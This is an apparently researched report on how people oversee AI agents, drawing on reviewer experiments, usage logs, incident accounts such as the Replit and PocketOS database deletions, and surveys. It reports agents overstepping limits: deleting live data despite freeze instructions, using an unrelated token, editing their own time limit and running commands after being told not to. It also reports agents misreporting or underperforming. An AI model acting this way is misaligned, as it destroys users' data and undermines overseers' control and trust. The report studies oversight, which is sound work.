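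A similar mistake in the warehouse would be to match each day's snowfall with the next day's deliveries. The manager would still see snow, late parcels and busy Saturdays on the chart, and might conclude that snow takes a day to cause delays. To find the mistake, the manager would have to pick a day they remember well and follow it through both files.

### What a person needs in order to oversee an agent

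Passi and Singh list four conditions for effective oversight:

- Knowledge means understanding what the agent can do and where it tends to fail.
- Observation means seeing its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its output.
- Control, in their narrower use of the word, means setting limits, such as which tools and data the agent may use.
- Intervention means pausing, redirecting or undoing its work in time.

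Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is useful only to someone who can tell when to press it. In the systems observed, builders concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. The person who answers the prompt may then have formal authority but not know enough to use it, like the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model.

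They also distinguish between auditing an agent after it has finished, monitoring it while it works, and steering it before it starts. Auditing exposed the fly shortcut, but it can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a run in which a system of five agents had to answer a trivia question about which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A list of birthplaces and a map are enough to check this answer, but the length of the record becomes a serious problem when an answer has no such check.

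Monitoring adds time pressure, because the agent keeps working while the person reads. Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing a few cues that an expert can judge quickly, such as Ryo's chart of alternating legs, instead of every action. The proposal is sensible, but the laboratory's scientists examined finished runs, so their work hardly tests it.

An operator steering an agent has to decide how much of the method to put in the instructions. The laboratory team compared short prompts, which gave only the goal, the data and the desired output, with long ones that also described intermediate steps. The project's supervisor worried that a long prompt could "smuggle a solution", so that success would no longer show what the agent could do. An operator who only wants the work done does not have this worry, but can write a long prompt only if they know the method, which they are least likely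 to know when they could not have produced the result themselves.

A written limit may also fail if the agent can change it. In 2024, the company Sakana AI tested its research system, The AI Scientist. When some experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

These cases show that an agent can reach an acceptable number by an unacceptable method, and how experts found this out. They can't show how often it happens, because Passi and Singh chose them as illustrations. The laboratory is also unusual because its team studies how agents fail, so it had a reason to open the records of a run that had apparently succeeded. A biologist with a deadline might not have done so. Measuring how often reviewers miss errors requires an experiment in which someone knows where the errors are.

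### Why reviewers stop looking

Researchers studied people who supervise machines long before there were AI agents. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarizes later research that found people monitor reliable automation less closely. They may also accept its recommendations instead of looking for evidence themselves, a tendency called automation bias.

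More failures can go uncaught after an agent becomes more reliable if its reviewer checks less carefully. Suppose an agent fails in 2% of cases and its reviewer catches 80% of the failures, leaving uncaught failures in 0.4% of all cases. An update then halves the failure rate to 1%. If the reviewer relaxes and catches only 40% of the failures, the uncaught share rises to 0.6% of all cases.

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some of the others deliberately checked less when little was at stake, which is often reasonable. Others noticed they were checking less only after something had gone wrong.

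### Programmers looking for hidden defects

Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment with 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied tests, and in two it passed them but had a silent defect. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

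In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the total should have been zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 26 cases they followed the usual path described below, and they found the other two defects in other ways, such as by reading the code.

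| How far the participant got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Almost every participant checked something, so a record of who had checked would have been falsely reassuring. In 23 tasks, the check was too general to help, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to review its own code. In five others, the participant had the evidence on the screen but didn't recognize what it meant.

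Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes presumably went into repairing the defect, so the difference overstates the extra time spent checking. Participants' confidence ratings did little to reveal missed defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

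Feedback may have helped. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks addressed something that could go wrong. Practice with the tasks could also explain part of the improvement.

The effect of seeing the agent fail seemed to wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence.

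### Whether experts do better

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants who rated themselves as more expert programmers fixed more of their silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so people who delegate a lot don't seem to become better at checking.

A larger experiment found no benefit from expertise. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. Each judged up to ten assertions that a language model had written for short programs. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. A reviewer could in principle check a few assertions instead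 of reading a whole program.

Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 in both cases. Neither years of programming nor experience with assertions predicted who would do better.

One of the programs listed the numbers that two lists have in common, without repeats. The faulty assertion kept repeats, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required the answer [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed the mistake.

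Participants took an average of 123 seconds when they correctly rejected a faulty assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. Checks therefore took little time, and poor accuracy is the larger problem. These programmers caught 49% of the failures and wrongly rejected 26% of the good work. In the earlier example, where each uncaught failure caused a loss of 2,000, a much more accurate reviewer was worth using once about one result in 133 was bad. With the programmers' rates, that threshold rises to about one in 28.

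The threshold may be even higher in practice, because half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong by design, and reviewers who seldom see a bad result may check less carefully. But the participants had to judge unfamiliar code on the spot, and an operator reviewing work in their own field may do better.

### Whether explanations help

To test whether having an agent explain its work would help, Kaufman and colleagues added plain-English comments to some of the assertions. Comments that described the assertion exactly did not improve the programmers' accuracy, and they added about 20 seconds of reading time. When comments left out one of the assertion's requirements, participants were less accurate than with exact comments and more confident than with no comment.

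*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a young person and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

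The second study compared ways of summarizing what the agent had done. Participants spotted 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They took about nine minutes for each wrong answer with the list and seven with the flowchart. The two displays came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their reason was often that the agent's process looked reasonable.

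For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant step in the agent's record. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% with the ordinary record, but with so few people, that difference is too small to count as an improvement. They identified wrong answers faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident in it, rating their confidence 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. They may have been reassured by a row of green check marks, some of which were wrong.

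Reviewing the procedure did expose the error in the fly case, probably because Ryo's team compared the agent's actual calculation with the laboratory's rule to average each fly first. Many participants in the browser study only asked whether the plan made sense. "Compare the flies' speeds with the light on and off" is a sensible plan, and a flowchart could have shown it without revealing that the agent had used one fly.

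An agent's explanation also gives people more to check. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI assistance increased programmers' workload when they were trying to understand code, regardless of their experience. The proposed reason is that they had to follow the code while comparing the assistant's explanation with their own understanding. An agent's explanation may also omit that the agent could have done better. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that a model had done worse work on some tasks without disclosing it.

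### AI systems as reviewers

Software companies already use AI agents to review code, partly because other agents write more of it than people can review. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested how many bugs such reviewers catch. They collected 1,000 changes to public software projects, each containing a bug that people had confirmed. Human reviewers had found half of these bugs before the change became part of the program, and the other half were found only later.

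The AI reviewers did not know there was a bug to find. The best one, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases. It found 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64% of those they had missed. A review cost about $3 and took ten minutes. The best result from a model released in February 2026 was 47.7%, so the top result rose by about 24 percentage points in five months.

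By these figures, people and the best AI reviewer would together catch 82% of the bugs: the half that people found and 64% of the rest. Yang and colleagues chose the bugs to give that even split, so the 50% does not show how many bugs people catch in general. The test also covers only bugs that somebody eventually found, and does not count false alarms. On code from a large company, the AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because finding more of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project. Misleading descriptions of a change also sometimes fooled the AI reviewers, as explanations can fool people.

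People still have to decide which review findings to act on. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Adoption rates alone can't show whether the agents' suggestions were worse or developers ignored some good ones. Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which AI reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time.

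AI reviewers can be useful in research because they read material that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Several were impressed that the AI had read the code behind a paper, and one admitted they don't regularly do this because it takes too long. Another thought an AI's criticism was probably correct but couldn't be certain because they hadn't read all of the code. With a specific criticism, an expert at least knows where to look.

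People and agents may also notice different problems. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that one person ran with a team of agents. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person could judge whether the results made physical sense. Errors that the person caught in others' work made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections in the three experiments, and those that the lead agent caught made up 18%, 25% and 22%. These percentages include only errors that somebody caught, so they don't measure how many the whole team missed.

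### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

An operator could also divide a job among several agents and have them review one another's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on two programming tasks and ten consulting proposals. One programming task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

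The agents had to choose between saving money and catching more cases of sepsis, because no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and even treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, and each coder wrote one part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it than when a single agent did. With Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 the gap was about 35 points, and with the two other models it was 5 points or less. On the second programming task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So an operator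 who has tested one agent can't assume a team of the same agents will behave similarly.

Part of the gap on the sepsis task could reflect a deliberate choice to save money, but the teams also checked less. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they found it. The coders tended to stay within their own parts. In the warehouse, one agent might schedule the vans and another the dock's opening hours. Each schedule could be reasonable on its own, but the vans could still arrive after the dock closes.

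When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours, the estimated gap across models fell from 24 points to 4. This suggests that less checking explains most of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker for the news recommender. The researchers used another Claude model to identify the behaviours in the agents' records, so any mistakes it made would affect the estimate.

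Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a separate reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everyone, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder they were personally responsible for safety didn't eliminate the gap either.

Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any coder's files. Having a lead helped unevenly by itself. Results were most reliable when there was a safety lead and the manager also wrote a document setting out what the finished system had to achieve before dividing up the work. With both, teams came close to the single agent's safety score on nearly every model in both programming tasks. The document seemed to make the agents' decisions more cautious,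 while the lead made it more likely that somebody tested the whole program.

The experiment used only Claude models, so the remedy may work differently with others. When all the agents run on one model, a safety lead also shares its team's weaknesses. It can run the complete program when nobody else would, but it may well overlook a mistake that every copy of the model tends to make.

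## Records and incidents from agents in use

The evidence on agents in use comes from logs, which show how much freedom people give their agents and how often they step in, and from public accounts by people whose agents did serious damage. Nobody has a complete list of the errors these agents make, so researchers can't count how many errors people miss, as they can when they test reviewers on work with known errors.

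### Two sets of logs

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of the company's own logs. One comes from Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish and see how long the agent works, when it stops and when the user interrupts, but people use the product overwhelmingly for programming. The other comes from the public API, through which thousands of customers run Claude inside their own software. Those customers do many kinds of work, but Anthropic cannot reliably link their requests into sessions, so it sampled 998,481 individual tool calls, each with the instructions and conversation around it.

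Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude judge how complex each task was, whether a person was involved and how much could go wrong.

| What Anthropic measured | Logs | Lower experience or complexity | Higher experience or complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves every action automatically | Claude Code | About 20% (fewer than 50 past sessions) | Over 40% (about 750 past sessions) |
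| Turns that the user interrupts | Claude Code | 5% (about 10 past sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | API | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (complex tasks) |

The median turn, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

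The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic infers from this that existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the figure with a test by the evaluation group METR, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures how hard a task is and its own measures how long the agent runs. Giving more freedom to an agent that fails half of its long tasks makes sense only when somebody can tell the failures from the successes, so part of the gap between what models can handle and what people allow may be sensible caution.

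The fall in human involvement from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones is more worrying. The simplest tasks include editing a line of code, while the complex ones include writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. People therefore seem least involved in the work whose results they are least likely to be able to judge unaided. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who grant agents more freedom anyway.

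Across the whole API sample, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8% of calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a job of 125 calls would contain one irreversible call on average, though such calls probably cluster in certain jobs. Many of them must be harmless, as most emails are.

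All of these API percentages are based on calls, so long jobs count for more than short ones. If a person watches nine jobs of ten calls each and nobody watches a tenth job of 210 calls, people are supervising 90% of the jobs but only 30% of the calls.

### Supervising or no longer looking

Anthropic attributes the Claude Code figures to a change in how people oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company therefore advises against rules that would require people to approve every action.

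Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, so step-by-step approval was already close to a formality. It warns of "approval fatigue", but the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts.

The other possible explanation is that people pay less attention as they get used to an agent that mostly works, as research on automation bias would predict. The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because the published figures combine all of a group's sessions. Suppose nobody ever interrupts a session in which every action goes through automatically. New users would then have to interrupt about 6% of turns in their other sessions to reach 5% overall, and experienced users 15% to reach 9%, assuming both kinds of session have the same number of turns. This extreme case is probably not what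 happened, but it would produce the published totals with no supervision at all in the automatic sessions.

Many user interruptions of agents aren't corrections. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

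Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 from August to December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled (with Claude judging the successes). Anthropic takes this fall as a sign that staff could safely trust the agent with more, and the rise among outside users as a sign of active supervision. Each reading is reasonable by itself, but if both a rise and a fall count as good signs, the number of interventions is a weak test of whether oversight is working. A better test would require knowing which turns went wrong and in how many of them the user intervened in time.

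Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Asking more often on harder tasks is useful and suggests that the agent can gauge its own uncertainty to some extent, though as Anthropic says, it doesn't show that the agent asks at the right moments.

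Anthropic's interpretation seems plausible for programming, where people can run tests and return to an earlier version of the code. The company notes that the same shift may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent, so there is little evidence yet about law or medicine.

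The researchers checked Claude's judgements by hand and found that it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement in a call, but it sometimes reported involvement when there was none. The 87%, 67% and 73% are therefore upper bounds on the involvement visible in a call. Anthropic could not see whether a customer had somebody review the finished work later, and it could not always distinguish real work from tests. The group of calls with the highest risk score consisted of attempts to plant hidden backdoors that steal login keys, and Anthropic believes that many such calls came from security evaluations.

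All this evidence covers one provider's agents in late 2025 and early 2026, and the product has changed since. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that on most plans the agent would soon, by default, stop asking for approval at each step. The change was still reaching some of Anthropic's apps in late October. In February, users had to choose to run the agent without approvals. Now many will do so without changing a setting, so the share of such sessions is a much weaker sign of how much people trust the agent.

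### How much people steer at the AI companies themselves

Later figures come from two companies that use agents to build AI. Google DeepMind found that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report for one of its models. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from below 1% in February. The August figure, which Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It relies on ratings by the company's own models and covers work under human supervision.

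Anthropic's 26% and the 88% may overlap, so the 26% is not comparable with the 12% left after subtracting 88 from 100. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run is slow. The agent chooses the experiments, runs them and writes a fix, and the researcher reads the fix and asks for one change. The agent led this work and a human also steered the code change, so the job could count towards both figures.

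Agents can also speed up work considerably even when people steer them heavily. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

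The 88% figure is high, given that these companies know their agents better than almost any customer could and have good reason to save their engineers' time. But it doesn't show how well anyone checks the agents' work, because "steer or contribute" could mean rewriting half of a change or adding a sentence to the instructions.

Outsiders can confirm only part of this. METR's evaluators had unusually wide access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain about what it meant.

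### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was nine days into a trial of Replit's programming agent. He had given it an ordinary task, which *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* describes as building the front end, or user screens, for a database of business contacts.

He then told the agent to freeze the code. According to SFist (2025), it had also been told to show all proposed changes before making them. It deleted the live database anyway. The database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to The Greek Courier (2025).

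The agent could do this because it had access to the production database, which holds an app's live data, while it was still developing the app. The freeze was only a request in the conversation, and no setting enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data. In the post that LatestLY reproduces, he called this unacceptable and wrote that Replit had started to separate development and production databases automatically.

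When Lemkin asked about a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, the agent told him it was impossible in this case. He believed it at first, but the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) describes him as recovering the data manually. The Stack is less sympathetic to Lemkin and points out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback, including its effect on database changes.

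Masad confirmed the deletion, but other details of the incident are disputed. The entry on Replit in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, lists "significant data loss", fabricated test results and fake data. The data loss is hard to reconcile with Lemkin's post about the rollback. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) attributes the story to Lemkin's claims. He posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked". A language model produces such an explanation afterwards, in answer to a question, so it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

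Replit's current documentation describes two separate ways to recover data. Rolling back development work never changes the production database, which has its own continuous history. This separation protects live data, but it also made a second recovery method necessary, because a development rollback would no longer restore that data.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, its programming agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a mismatch in the login details. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, recounts that the agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.

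The agent needed access, so it searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. Crane writes that nobody at the company knew it could do anything else, but Railway's tokens gave control over everything in an account. The agent sent one request, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live data, and Railway stored its backups there too, so they were also deleted.

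The newest backup stored elsewhere was three months old. PocketOS restored it, but on Saturday morning the rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

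The AI Incident Database records that Railway eventually helped to recover data. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the recovery came within an hour of Railway's chief executive engaging with Crane's thread. That fits Crane's timeline only if the hour began after Crane had published his long post, because the executive had already replied to him on the first day. Railway has also introduced a delay before deletions take effect, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

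Crane blames Cursor, whose advertised safeguards didn't stop the agent, and Railway, for its unrestricted tokens and its backups. He defers the question of the model's share of the responsibility. A critic could add that PocketOS kept a token where an agent could read it and had no recent backup anywhere else. Crane responds that Railway gave no warning of what the token could do, though he admits that Railway's documentation mentioned the backups.

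Some of the account also comes from the agent. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked, which he calls a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises readers to be skeptical of what a chatbot reports about itself. The command the agent sent, the token's permissions and the missing volume are better evidence because others can confirm them without relying on the agent.

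### Ordinary goals and too much access

Neither operator had asked for anything risky. Lemkin wanted some screens for a contact list, and PocketOS had a routine task in a test environment. The agents did these tasks in strange ways, but nobody needed to predict how in order to prevent the harm. Railway's system would have rejected the request if PocketOS's token had worked only for domains. And if PocketOS had kept a copy of Thursday night's data elsewhere, it would have lost less than a day of bookings.

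Instructions were a much weaker form of control. Both agents broke written rules, and when Crane asked, the one at PocketOS listed the rules it had broken. Companies' rules on permissions have to account for the difference between telling an agent not to do something and making it unable to do it.

The nine seconds are also a reason not to rely on interruption, because nobody can read, understand and stop a single request in that time. A user who watches an agent can still stop it when it goes wrong slowly, for example when it rewrites the wrong files. An approval prompt would have given a person a chance to stop the request, because it contained the word "volumeDelete". But that person would also have had to realise that the volume held live data, which the agent, by its own account, had not realised.

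The same problem affects the 0.8% of calls that Anthropic's study classed as irreversible, because Claude judged each call from the text around it. The text around the PocketOS request described a staging task and may not have shown where Railway kept its backups, so a labeller could easily have taken the request for the deletion of a test volume. Whether somebody can undo an action often depends on who is trying and on facts outside the conversation. Railway could recover this data but PocketOS could not, and the recovery came too late for the rental firms, which had needed the data on the Saturday.

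The particular step was a surprise in both cases, but this type of failure was already known by April 2026. The Replit deletion had happened nine months earlier, and Crane lists earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from December 2025 in which the agent ran more commands after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". An operator who read these could have concluded that an agent may delete things against instructions, but would have had no idea when or how.

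### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

An operator can't estimate how likely another deletion is from two famous ones in nine months. That would require dividing the number of failures by the number of occasions on which one could have happened, and public reports include neither number.

If the public hears of ten deleted databases in a year, the reported failure rate depends on how many jobs agents with access to live data did that year. The rate is one in a million if they did ten million jobs, and one in a thousand if they did 10,000. In the earlier example, where an uncaught failure cost 20,000, checking every job paid for itself once failures were more common than about one in 1,300, so the operator should check at the second rate but not at the first. The number of reports alone therefore doesn't show whether to check every job. Anthropic's million sampled calls don't provide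 the failure rate either, because they come from one provider and don't show how the jobs turned out.

The count of failures is also incomplete, because firms choose whether to disclose them. Lemkin and Crane both wrote about their losses in public, and Crane's post drew 4.5 million views, according to ChatAI. A firm with no audience, or with a cautious lawyer, may tell nobody. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour and gave a few examples in its post on permission prompts. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server, another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and others attempted changes to a production database. Outsiders know of these only because the company chose to mention them. For one of its tests, Anthropic collected 52 real cases of agents going too far. In each case an employee had refused the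 action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the collection excludes actions that nobody noticed.

Publicity can also inflate the count. The AI Incident Database links five reports to the Replit deletion and three to the PocketOS deletion, so counting reports would measure press interest. Human engineers also delete live databases, but a database of AI incidents doesn't include those cases, so its entries can't show whether agents are worse than people.

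Severity is just as hard to judge from these records. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, lists significant data loss, as the other database does for Replit. The data was recovered in both cases, but a tally based on these entries would count two large losses.

An operator can use its own records to better estimate how often an agent causes damage, provided that it logs every job in which the agent could reach live data and checks for damage after each one, including those that seemed to go well. The estimate would apply only to that operator's agent, tasks and permissions, and measuring the rate of a rare failure would take a great many jobs.

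## How organisations set the limits: surveys and written policies

Organisations have to decide how much freedom to give an agent before they have enough of their own records to estimate how often it fails. Surveys show how managers describe that decision, and written policies show what governments and AI companies want organisations to do.

### What executives expected in 2025

In spring 2025, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 2,102 people in 116 countries about AI in their organisations and interviewed 11 executives. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) identifies a tension between supervision and autonomy. A company owns an agent as it owns a machine, but the agent's output can be unpredictable, so someone has to supervise it much as they would an employee. However, every approval slows the agent, and companies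 want agents largely for speed and scale.

Of the respondents, 10% agreed that AI systems had decision-making authority at the time, and 35% expected them to have it in three years. The share who said AI worked independently of people was 14%, and 39% expected it to by then. Ransbotham and colleagues call the first change 250% growth in AI's decision-making authority, but the figure compares shares of respondents who agreed with a statement. It doesn't measure how many decisions AI makes or how important they are. One respondent may have agreed because software sorts the company's email, and another because software approves loans.

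The executives set different limits. Margery Connor, chief data and analytics officer at the oil company Chevron, said a person there always reviews the output to decide whether it makes sense. Chandra Kapireddy, who used to run generative AI at the American bank Truist, knew of no use in financial services that affected decisions about customers without a human in the loop, but Truist ran some low-risk systems without one. The software company SAP built a central hub through which its business applications reach language models, so it can apply the same security, privacy and compliance rules to all of them.

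Chevron's arrangement works only if the reviewer can judge the output, and experiments suggest that many reviewers can't. Truist has to sort its tasks by risk correctly in advance, but PocketOS's job in a test environment would probably have counted as low-risk until the agent deleted the live data. SAP's rules apply whether or not anyone is watching, but a privacy rule won't detect a wrong forecast.

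BCG sponsored the study and employs three of its five authors. The firm advises companies on large AI projects, so it benefits if executives follow the study's recommendation to redesign their organisations around agents. The survey answers may still be sincere, but they are opinions and expectations. The study did not measure whether companies that supervised their agents more closely had fewer errors, or how much of the benefit of using agents they gave up.

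### What companies report going wrong

Newer surveys ask about experience with agents. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) conducted one for Cequence Security, which sells products that protect and govern agents. According to Cequence's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, the survey covered 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. TechInformed reports that 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope or authorised access. This total includes 29% who reported a measurable impact, such as data exposure or financial loss, and 36% who caught the agent before it did material harm.

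Two other surveys used different definitions. The polling firm Harris surveyed 685 chief information officers in eight countries for Dataiku, which sells an AI platform (The News International, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue*, 2026). Economist Enterprise, in an announcement carried by AAP (2026), reported surveying more than 800 people in business with support from the data-security company Rubrik.

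| Survey | Who paid for or supported it | What counted | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA | Cequence Security | Agent acted outside its scope or access | 65% |
| EMA | Cequence Security | The same, with measurable impact | 29% |
| Harris Poll | Dataiku | Agent broke company policy and affected the business or its customers | 31% |
| Economist Enterprise | Rubrik | A disruptive incident related to an agent | 98% |

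The figures depend heavily on the definition used. The two surveys that require an effect on the business give similar figures, but their samples differ enough that this could be a coincidence. "Disruptive" could mean anything from a few hours of lost work to the loss of a database. In a sponsored survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 47% reported a security incident that involved an agent, which falls between the other figures.

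These percentages count organisations, not jobs, so, like public incident reports, they don't measure how often agents fail. A company that gives its agents 100,000 jobs is far more likely to have at least one failure to report than a company that gives them 100, even if both have the same failure rate.

In the Harris poll, 53% of British chief information officers reported an incident, compared with an average of 31%. The News International infers that British organisations have a particular governance problem. If the eight countries contributed equally, the British figure comes from about 86 people and could be off by 11 percentage points either way. The gap is too large to be only chance, but it could reflect heavier use of agents rather than weaker governance.

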